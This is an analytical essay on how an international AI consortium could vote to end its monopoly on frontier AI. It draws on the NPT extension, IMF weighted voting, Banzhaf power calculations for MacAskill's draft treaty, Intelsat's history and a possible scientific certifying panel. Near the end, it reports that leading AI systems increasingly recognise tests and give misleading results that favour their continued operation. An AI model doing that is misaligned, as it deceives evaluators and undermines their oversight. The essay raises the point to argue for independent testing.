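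The Iran model would suit a provisional opening of AI development. Outsiders could develop frontier AI, but any member could report a serious danger, and exclusivity would return after thirty days unless the members voted to keep development open. This would make a mistaken opening much easier to reverse legally. But a government whose companies had moved ahead could refuse to recognise the return of exclusivity, just as Russia refused to recognise the sanctions.

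Iran also shows the opposite default, in which a body ends unless members vote to renew it. The returning sanctions had no end date, but the panel of experts meant to monitor them needed a renewed mandate. In September 2026 eleven members voted to extend it for another year and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved any of its proposed members. In March 2024 a Russian veto had also ended the work of the panel on North Korea by blocking its renewal.

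A state that cannot repeal a ban may still be able to remove the inspectors who check compliance with it. A treaty could keep exclusivity in force indefinitely and still fail if its inspectors' mandate expired every year. Associated Press reports that one option for Iran is a monitoring team run by Western governments, as happened for North Korea, but the states under suspicion are unlikely to accept its findings as impartial. It would be safer for the inspectors' mandate, like the ban, to continue until members vote to end it.

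### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

Voting worked somewhat better for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it reached the end of its first 25 years. Article X allowed a majority of the parties to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not include an option to let the treaty end, but it also did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

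In the early 1990s most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were unsure how they would vote on its extension, according to the PIR Center's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (2025). Any option needed a majority of all parties to the treaty, including those that didn't attend, so absences and abstentions made a majority harder to reach. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, put the number of parties at 178. The sponsors of an extension therefore needed 90 votes, compared with 86 for a majority of the roughly 170 states that observers expected to attend.

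The United States wanted the treaty to last forever, while many developing countries objected to the privileges it gave the nuclear powers. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, announced that a majority clearly existed and that a vote was unnecessary (United Nations, 1995). None of the 174 participating states objected, and the extension passed without a vote.

If a majority was enough, the sponsors of the 1995 NPT extension could have forced a vote and won, but they made concessions instead. According to the Acronym Institute, the extension came in a package with a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles. The conference also adopted a resolution on the Middle East. Arab states say they agreed to the extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution on Middle East*. The Arms Control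 Association's *The NPT in 1995* likewise says the resolution was necessary for an extension without a vote.

Presumably the sponsors accepted this tradeoff because a bare majority would have left dozens of resentful states inside a treaty that depends on their cooperation. An AI consortium would face much the same problem. Five votes out of nine might be enough to formally renew exclusivity, but the consortium would still need the other four members to police their own companies.

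The states that accepted the 1995 bargain also gave up their best leverage. Once the treaty was permanent, they could complain at review conferences if the nuclear powers moved slowly on disarmament, but they could no longer threaten to withhold their votes at the next renewal. Members of a consortium might likewise agree to a permanent monopoly in exchange for promises about sharing its benefits, and then find that they could not enforce those promises. A treaty could prevent this by capping each renewal at a few years, so that no single majority could make exclusivity permanent.

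### Leaving as a veto

Voting rules bind only the states that stay in the agreement. Finke recommends letting a member withdraw from an AI agreement on four months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to catch up with the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short for diplomacy, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

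The withdrawal clause also gives a technically advanced member an informal veto. Suppose eight of the nine states vote to keep exclusivity, and the ninth, which could build frontier AI alone, gives notice that it will withdraw. The other eight can let it leave, which ends the monopoly in practice, or offer to partially relax exclusivity to keep it in. The ninth state may therefore get most of what it wanted despite losing the vote. If it prepares a data centre during the notice period, it could begin training soon after it leaves.

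In the nine-state example, suppose that two of the states could build alone and that each wants an unsafe opening with probability 0.3, as before. If both would leave whenever the others refused, the monopoly would end in at least 51% of unsafe cases, the chance that at least one of the two wants to open. Even if each would leave after only one refusal in five, the figure would be at least 11%. It would make little difference whether the formal rule was six of nine, with its 2.5% chance of a vote for an unsafe opening, or unanimity, with its 0.002% chance.

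Some threats would be bluffs. Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, so a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation. But a state that withdraws lawfully doesn't break the rules, so its reputation would probably suffer less.

A member that wants to prolong the monopoly gains much less by threatening to leave, because its departure would not stop anyone else from building. It would do better to threaten to stop paying. If it funded 40% of the consortium's budget, it could warn that the organisation would lose its inspectors or its safety research after an opening. A large contributor that wanted an opening could use the same threat to get one, and equal votes would not protect smaller members in either case.

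Governments have rarely carried out threats to withdraw from arms control treaties. North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, took it back before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, though many members still don't recognise its departure. The treaty survived, partly because it had so many other members. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had only two sides, the United States and Russia, so it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. A monopoly on frontier AI is more like the ABM Treaty, because it could survive losing a dozen countries with no AI industry but perhaps not one leading developer.

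Negotiators could lengthen the notice period or leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke would leave it out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. But states are more willing to sign a treaty they can leave. A state might also be able to withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. But if the treaty named that danger, members could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

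## What changes if votes depend on contributions?

Equal votes suit small members better than large funders. A country that paid half of the consortium's bills could lose a vote to five countries that paid almost nothing. Large funders therefore tend to ask for weighted voting, in which members have unequal votes, usually in proportion to their contributions.

### Why funders ask for more votes

The best-known organisation that ties votes to contributions is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, summarises a model by Blomberg and Broz that treats the IMF as an insurance scheme, which rich countries pay into and poor countries draw on. In the model, rich countries contribute more willingly when contributions earn votes, because the votes give them control over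 how the IMF uses the money. Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, argued that neither institution could work efficiently without weighted votes.

A powerful state may stay out if it can't have extra votes. The United States seems to have stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, for this reason in 1994, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note. The note also lists drawbacks of weighted voting: stronger members can exploit weaker ones, and members comply less with the decisions. Lower compliance would be a problem for a consortium, which would need its members to police their own companies.

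MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought ties votes to shares in the project. The United States gets 52%. The eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to "countries in good standing", which include non-members that obey the training limits, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Negotiators would set the founders' shares first, and each founder would then pay in proportion to its share. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it already dominates AI and would probably continue to do so without a treaty.

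Equity also carries a share of the profits, which gives the voters a conflict of interest. Suppose the consortium earns $100 billion a year as a monopoly and $40 billion a year after an opening. With 52% of the equity, the United States would lose about $31 billion a year in profit, but it would still gain overall if its private AI companies gained more than that. A member with 2% of the equity and no AI companies of its own would lose $1.2 billion a year and gain little besides cheaper or better AI. Votes based on investment therefore let the monopoly's owners decide when it ends, and the owner most likely to want an opening is the one with the strongest private industry.

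### How often a vote is decisive

A country's share of the votes can differ from its power over the result. Petróczy mentions Luxembourg, which had a vote but no influence in the early Council of what became the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and a measure needed twelve to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favor had exactly eleven votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

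The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, list every combination of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal. For each member, count the combinations that would fail if that member left. Then divide the member's count by the sum of everyone's counts:

β_i = η_i / (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_n)

Here η_i is the number of winning combinations in which member i is decisive, and β_i is that member's share of the power. The index treats every combination as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin.

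In MacAskill's draft, major decisions need two thirds of the votes. To apply the index, assume that the four groups of shareholders each vote as a bloc, that countries in good standing can vote, and that governments buy all of the later shares. Four blocs can form sixteen combinations, counting the one in which nobody votes yes. Six of them reach two thirds:

| Combination voting yes | Votes | Decisive blocs |
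|---|---|---|
| United States, other founders | 67 | United States, other founders |
| United States, later investors | 75 | United States, later investors |
| United States, other founders, good standing | 77 | United States, other founders |
| United States, later investors, good standing | 85 | United States, later investors |
| United States, other founders, later investors | 90 | United States |
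| All four | 100 | United States |

The United States is decisive six times, the other founders twice, the later investors twice, and the countries in good standing never. Dividing by the total of ten gives them 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% of the power. The countries in good standing have 10% of the votes but, like Luxembourg, no power. Together with the United States alone, they have only 62% of the votes, which is too few to win, and any larger combination that wins with them would also win without them.

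The United States can block any major decision because everyone else together has only 48 votes. It alone decides ordinary matters, which need a simple majority.

### Small changes with large effects

These results are sensitive to small changes in vote shares. The United States and the other founders exceed the two-thirds threshold by only a third of a vote. If the United States had 51% of the votes and later investors 24%, the founders would fall short. American power would fall to 50% and the other founders' power to 10%, while later investors' power would rise to 30%. The countries in good standing would go from no power to 10% without gaining any votes.

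Petróczy reports that Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that in any weighted voting system with at least seven voters, a member can lose votes and gain power. Dreyer and Schotter later found that a proposed change at the IMF would have done this to 38 countries. Negotiators who argue only over vote percentages could therefore give away power without meaning to.

The assumption that the eight governments vote as one also matters a lot. Suppose they split their 15% equally, giving each just under two votes, and decide separately. The United States then needs all eight if nobody else supports it. If even one refuses, it needs the countries in good standing or the later investors. The 10% share now has more power than the eight founders combined.

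The draft is also inconsistent about the founders. In MacAskill's main text, major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine), as well as two thirds of the votes. His treaty text in the appendix omits the founder requirement. The table below shows how much that requirement matters if the two other groups still vote as blocs.

| Rule | United States | Eight other founders together | Good standing | Later investors |
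|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds, other founders vote as a bloc | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Two thirds, other founders vote separately | 52% | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| The same, plus six of nine founders | 21% | 65% | 7% | 7% |

The missing condition would raise the eight allies' share of the power from 12% to 65%. Any four of them could block an opening, even with only 7.5% of the votes between them. Real allies don't vote at random, and a government that depends on American protection may find it hard to refuse. Still, restoring this one-sentence condition would do more for these countries than doubling their shares. Even with 30% of the votes instead of 15%, they could not block an opening backed by the United States and the later investors if those two held the other 70%.

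### Which votes count towards two thirds?

Companies can buy equity in MacAskill's project, but they get no votes. The draft doesn't say whether their shares count towards the total when the organisation calculates the two-thirds threshold.

If companies buy the whole 23% and only voting shares count, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can pass any major decision alone. If the organisation instead counts all the equity, a major decision still needs 66.67 votes, although only 77 exist. The other founders could then block any major decision by voting together, because the United States and the countries in good standing would have only 62 votes between them.

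It is also unclear whether countries in good standing vote at all. The main text divides their 10% under the heading of vote distribution, which suggests they do. But the appendix lists influence over decisions as something members get beyond the benefits of good standing. Board seats also go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and a country that receives free shares has not invested anything.

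If these countries have no votes, the United States gains because the total shrinks to 90. Two thirds would then be 60 votes, so the United States would need eight more rather than nearly fifteen. Five of the eight allies could supply them, again assuming equal shares. The United States could also act alone once companies had bought 12 of the 23 available points, instead of 22.

Votes based on contributions could cause the most trouble at the start, because investors buy the last 23% of shares in stages and nobody holds them at first. If unsold shares don't count, the United States begins with the same 52 votes out of 77 and keeps a two-thirds majority until other governments buy more than one percentage point. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so under the appendix's rules the United States could rewrite the voting rules alone during this period. The condition about founding members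 would prevent this, since the United States would still need five allies.

### Opening the field with 52%

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the design is meant to give other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Other countries' influence therefore depends heavily on the list of major decisions, which omits changes to the training limit.

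A lawyer for the allies could still give two reasons why the United States is not allowed to raise that limit alone. The list begins with "include", so it may not be complete. The limit of 10^27 operations is also in the treaty, and changing a treaty normally takes an amendment, which needs two thirds. But the draft adds that the limit may vary over time and that this is "up to Intelsat for AGI", which suggests an ordinary decision of the organisation. On the present wording, the American case for acting alone seems slightly stronger.

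The United States might not need to change the limit. The organisation can approve individual training runs above it, and these approvals aren't on the list of major decisions either. With 52% of the votes, the United States could approve American companies' runs and refuse everyone else's, so exclusivity would end only for American companies.

MacAskill includes some physical protection against the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and decrypting its models would require two thirds of the founders. But these measures cover only what the project owns. A private data centre in Texas would have no such switch, so the measures would do little to stop the United States from ending the monopoly against the other founders' wishes.

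### The American veto at the IMF

At the IMF, a funder can hold a veto with a much smaller share. Most decisions need a simple majority, but some need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022). Petróczy puts the American share at 16.49%, which leaves all the other members together with 83.51%, just short of 85%. Japan has the next largest share, 6.14%, so no other country can block a decision alone.

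The Banzhaf index barely reflects this veto. At a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of the power in Petróczy's calculations, well above its share of the votes. At 85% it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany. Combinations that reach such a high threshold usually do so by a small margin, so nearly all of them would fail if they lost any large member. The index therefore hardly distinguishes between a member that almost every winning combination needs and one that they all need. It also understates the veto under the founders' condition in MacAskill's main text, where the United States has only 21% of the power although nothing major can pass without it. Anyone choosing a voting rule for an opening should therefore check separately who can block it.

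Petróczy would set the IMF's voting threshold at 58% or 60%, where each member's power comes closest to its share of the votes. That is sensible for a lender that wants influence to follow economic weight, but it is a poor reason to choose a threshold for opening AI development. There, the consequences of a wrong decision matter more than whether each shareholder gets the influence it paid for.

Copying the IMF's 85% threshold into MacAskill's draft would also let later investors, with their 23%, block any decision subject to it, just as the United States can. If one government bought enough of those shares, it would have a veto by itself, which it could not get under a two-thirds rule. MacAskill wants to encourage China to join as a non-founding member, so Washington would surely notice that China could gain this veto.

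The IMF's latest quota increase shows how the American veto works in practice. The IMF (2023) announced in December 2023 that governors with 92.86% of the votes had approved a 50% increase in quotas, the sums that members commit to the institution. The United States must have voted yes, since the others could not have reached that figure without it. But the increase takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the United States was not among them.

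The IMF lists the American quota at about 83 billion special drawing rights, its unit of account. That is roughly 17.4% of the old total, slightly more than the American share of votes, because every member also gets some basic votes regardless of what it pays. Even if every other country consented, their quotas would make up only about 82.6% of the old total.

The IMF quota increase is held up in Congress. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Treasury Secretary Bessent and his predecessor, Janet Yellen, both supported it, but that a spending bill passed in March had left it out. Some Republicans thought the deal favoured China because it promised a later revision of the quotas. The deadline for consent moved to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core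 Missions* (2026) reports that Bessent was still trying to secure approval in October. Congress did not approve the previous increase, which members agreed in 2010, until December 2015.

An opening could stall in the same way. If it needed formal consent from members with 85% of the shares, an American president could vote for it and Congress could still delay it for five years by doing nothing. Exclusivity would continue throughout, even if no government had voted against ending it. A treaty could avoid this by making the vote final, but legislatures might then refuse to ratify the treaty.

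A funder can also keep its veto while paying less. The United States has let its share fall over the years, reducing its financial commitments and making room for new members, but has protected its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Once a country safely has enough votes to block a decision, more votes add little to its veto power.

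Shares that change slowly cause a different problem. China's part of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its votes at the IMF and similar bodies did not keep up. The Congressional Research Service notes that many people see this as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Two development banks can coexist, but an AI monopoly would end if a consortium member built a rival because its votes no longer matched its strength. Revising the shares regularly would reduce that danger, but the IMF's experience suggests that the member with the veto may delay revisions.

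### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, lost its protected position. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Members invested capital and earned returns, and their votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

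The United States still needed the support of at least some Europeans for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

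A threshold that falls with time would be dangerous for an AI opening, because a member that wanted to open could refuse to compromise for sixty days and then need fewer allies for a decision that might be irreversible. The rule is a clever answer to deadlock, and it suits a satellite launch, where waiting costs money and a mistake loses one satellite.

The 1964 agreements did not allow members to set up their own regional systems. But the agreements were only interim, and they obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent ones. The United States had accepted this to get a quick deal on favourable terms. It wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, but the permanent agreements included a procedure for setting up separate systems. They also capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, so it could no longer win an ordinary vote alone.

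Governments made this change, not the usage-weighted committee that ran Intelsat. The committee wrote a report on the alternatives in 1968, and governments then negotiated for more than two years, using a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. At the final conference, changing any unresolved part of the text required a two-thirds majority. The agreements took effect in February 1973, four years after the first conference opened. MacAskill's draft allows five years after AGI for the equivalent step, which leaves little room for delay, and AI may change much more in four years than satellites did.

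Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It began to compete with domestic systems in the 1970s and with regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost ordinary telephone calls to fibre-optic cables, which no rule about satellites could have stopped. An AI monopoly that bans only large training runs could weaken in a similar way if outsiders found methods that needed less computing power.

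By 2001, when Intelsat became a private company, the rich countries had largely stopped supporting it. Competition had forced it to cut its prices, and its ban on price discrimination prevented it from charging poorer countries more to make up the difference. The United States had also lost one of its original reasons for supporting Intelsat, which was to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

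So a formal vote probably mattered less than the wishes of the richest members. The United States, the largest member, did not always get its way, as the permanent agreements show, but Intelsat could not keep its special position once the United States and other wealthy countries stopped valuing it. MacAskill's organisation would depend even more on one government, because the United States would hold a majority of the votes, host half the computing power and be home to most of the companies waiting to compete.

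The United States' partners would have some leverage outside the voting rules. In the 1960s the Europeans considered building a rival satellite system but found that they lacked the technology. They wanted to renegotiate later because they expected to catch up. Forethought points out that waiting to renegotiate may not work for AI if the American lead grows. But the United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML supplies parts of the chip supply chain that are currently irreplaceable. With equal shares among the allies, the Netherlands would have less than 2% of the votes, but if the United States let in new developers against Dutch wishes, the Netherlands could refuse to export the machines that those developers' chipmakers need.

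## Could an independent scientific panel decide?

Governments that vote on an opening weigh their own interests as well as the evidence. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from governments, and they can assess the technical evidence themselves. By contrast, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

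A panel can also work quickly. The UN General Assembly appointed this one in February 2026, and it published its first report in July. It then studied that summer's break-in at Hugging Face and published its conclusions on 21 September, as announced in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But the AI panel mostly reviews existing research. A certifier would probably have to order its own tests of frontier models, which would take longer.

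### Advice, a key or the whole decision

A treaty could give a panel one of three mandates. An advisory panel reports to the member states, which then decide. They can ignore its advice, as governments in the whaling commission have done with their own scientists. A panel with a veto has more power because the states cannot end exclusivity without its approval, though they can still choose to keep exclusivity after the panel approves ending it. A panel that decides alone can end exclusivity even if the states object.

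Suppose the nine states from the earlier example, where opening requires six votes, also have a scientific panel. The panel wrongly approves one in ten unsafe openings and wrongly refuses one in ten safe ones. Assume also that the panel's mistakes are independent of the states' mistakes, and that the states ignore the panel if it only advises.

| Panel's mandate | Opens when safe | Opens when unsafe |
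|---|---|---|
| Advises, and states ignore it | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| Holds a key | 89.3% | 0.25% |
| Decides alone | 90% | 10% |

The key cuts unsafe openings to about one in 400 and blocks roughly a tenth of the safe ones. That seems a good trade-off for anyone who fears an early opening, provided governments keep judging for themselves, which they may stop doing once they have a panel to rely on. If each state approved with probability 0.9 whenever the panel did, 9.9% of unsafe openings would pass, hardly fewer than if the panel decided alone.

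The panel's mandate also affects who is worth capturing. If the panel decides alone, a company that wants to enter the market only has to win over the panel. If ending the monopoly requires approval from both the panel and the states, the company has to win over both, while the consortium, which gains from delay, could block the decision by winning over either one.

### What can scientists settle?

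Scientists are well qualified to judge whether a test shows what its designers claim. Suppose 300 independent attempts to break a model's safeguards all fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar attempts by outsiders would succeed. A panel can calculate and explain this, but it has no special authority to say whether 100 successes are tolerable, or whether cheaper medicine in one country justifies more cyberattacks in another.

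Some choices that look technical, such as the confidence level, involve a judgement about risk. At 99% confidence, the same 300 failures would rule out only success rates above about 1.5%. A panel that picks the lower confidence level accepts, on everyone's behalf, a greater chance of being wrong.

Choosing which dangers to study is another such judgement. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for emphasising frontier AI and catastrophic risk and giving much less space to the harms of existing systems. They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the research interests of its best-known members.

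One way to separate the two kinds of question is to put them in different documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish the argument that a system is safe from the description of the decision and the reasons for framing it that way. In a consortium, the panel could write the safety argument and the states could write the rest. Barrett and colleagues would also require decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, and to list the parts they don't understand. That might discourage ministers from copying the panel's answer. The method has had only a light trial, on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI extinction risk, and nobody has yet tried its tests of understanding on a real decision-maker.

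### Finke's objection and his narrower questions

Finke considers putting the largest question to an expert council directly. The council would estimate, for example, how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause human extinction within 25 years, and compare this with the risk under the agreement. (As printed, his rule would end the agreement if it was substantially lowering the risk. He presumably means the reverse.)

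He expects states to resist such a council, because they may weigh the dangers differently or be more or less cautious than its members. They would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

How much power states would give up depends on the council's mandate. An advisory council takes no decisions away from them. If ending the monopoly requires both the council's approval and a vote by states, states more cautious than the council can still vote against ending it, but less cautious states have to wait for the council. Resistance to this arrangement would therefore come mainly from countries eager to end the monopoly, which are likely to include those with the strongest AI companies. A council that decides alone would threaten both groups, because it could overrule either.

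Finke suggests instead giving the council narrower questions that the states themselves consider central. The states could list technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and have the council judge whether somebody has solved them. One might be to build an AI system with a mathematical proof that it cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or with a proven limit on how often it does. The system would also have to deliver a good share of the economic benefit of an unrestricted one. Another might be to build a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from the concepts it uses internally. Finke also suggests requiring every government to report on how it would cope with advanced AI.

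These questions are easier for states to accept, because the states choose them. But a council could correctly find that researchers had solved every listed problem while AI remained dangerous for a reason nobody had listed. Finke says that none of his conditions would be enough alone, and he doesn't recommend any particular one. A panel with narrow questions should therefore have a duty to report dangers that its questions miss, even if it has no power to act on them. The listed problems could also be too hard to solve. Many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach, and if they are right, a treaty that required it would make the monopoly permanent.

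### Nine experts, one source of data

As with the nine states, a panel of nine experts is much safer than a single one only if its members make separate mistakes.

Suppose each of the panel's nine experts has a 20% chance of mistaking an unsafe opening for a safe one. If they judge independently and the majority decides, the panel makes that mistake only when at least five experts do, which happens in about 2% of unsafe cases.

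Now suppose that the experts trained in the same few laboratories and use the same data. In half of all cases they rely on one set of test results, which misleads all nine of them 20% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Each expert is still wrong 20% of the time, but the panel's error rate is now

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

That is more than five times the rate for independent experts. Adding experts would barely help, because the shared results mislead all of them in 10% of unsafe cases.

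The same thing happens if the panel averages numerical estimates. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the average of n experts' estimates is only as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and forty are equivalent to 1.95, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two.

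The UN panel shows how real experts come to rely on the same data. Its members warn that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including benchmark scores. The problem would be worse under a monopoly, because the consortium would run the only frontier laboratory and so produce nearly all the data on frontier models.

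An AI system could also mislead the whole panel. The UN Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Nine experts who relied on the same misleading result would all make the same mistake. It would be better for three teams to design separate tests and write down their conclusions before seeing each other's work. A model might still recognise all three tests, but this would protect against shared errors better than having thirty more experts read the same results.

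### When the experts disagree

A certifier has to approve or refuse even when experts disagree, whereas a scientific report can leave the disagreement open. The treaty therefore needs to specify in advance how the certifier will decide in such cases.

In the example with shared data, requiring all nine experts to agree, instead of a majority, would reduce wrong approvals of unsafe openings only from 11% to 10%, because the experts already all agree when the shared results are misleading. If the experts are also wrong about safe openings 20% of the time, in the same pattern, the requirement would reduce approvals of safe openings from 89% to 47%. A high threshold mainly adds delay when experts share data, although it is a strong protection when states judge separately.

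A panel's decision can depend as much on how it combines its members' estimates as on the estimates themselves. Suppose a treaty allows an opening if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand. Eight experts put it at one in 10,000, and the ninth puts it at one in ten. The median is one in 10,000, which would allow the opening, but the average is about one in 90, which would block it. Neither method is always right. The ninth expert may have noticed something the others missed, which the median would ignore. But that expert may also be wrong, and a single pessimist should not be able to block an opening forever by naming a large number.

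The chair has most of the responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair has the final say on who joins the writing group and tries, with the secretariat, to bring members to a consensus. An advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on the work. If differences persist, the report can note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel* page. Yoshua Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

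The UN panel published its first report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this smoothed over disagreements the panel was supposed to document. Britain had asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for managing differences of opinion.

A panel could have more formal rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the EU's scientific panel on AI adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, and those rules must cover voting.

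If the panel only advises, recording dissent in a footnote is enough. If its approval is required to end the monopoly, a dissenter should at least be able to force another test before the monopoly ends, provided he or she can name a result that would settle the matter. If no test could settle it because members disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the panel should report both sides' views and return the question to the states to decide.

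### The UN panel's first year

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to such a global panel, but it can only advise. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members with three-year terms and one summary report a year, which must not prescribe policy. The panel may also issue briefs on particular topics, but it may not cover military AI. A certifier with the same mandate could therefore approve an opening without considering its military consequences.

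More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint of a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee, who it believed had a role in managing a large state-owned bank. A body that only writes reports can survive American opposition, but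 giving it authority over the American AI industry would be far harder.

The panel is fairly well insulated from governments, since its findings need no UN approval. Its independence from industry is more doubtful. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the head of a Microsoft AI laboratory in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, but when the first report came out, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations from individual members. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give amounts or conditions.

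*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. This does not prove that anyone slanted a finding, and the panel's September brief did not help OpenAI. But companies outside the monopoly would have much more to gain from a panel that could open the market to them, so its rules on appointment and pay would need to be stronger.

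The panel's findings so far suggest that it would refuse an opening today. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late, and it considers current methods of evaluating AI underdeveloped. Bengio said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. If a treaty required such a guarantee, the panel might never be able to approve an opening, whereas a treaty that only required the risk to fall below a stated level would at least give the panel something to measure.

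The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at its 82nd session, which begins that year, so states can change or end the panel if they dislike its work. A certifier whose mandate was up for review just before a decision on an opening would know which finding the states wanted.

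### Letting governments edit the findings

The climate panel gives governments a much larger role. They help define its questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence and write the reports.

This makes the summary politically useful, because a government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. But approval is slow, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. When governments negotiated the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding it, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

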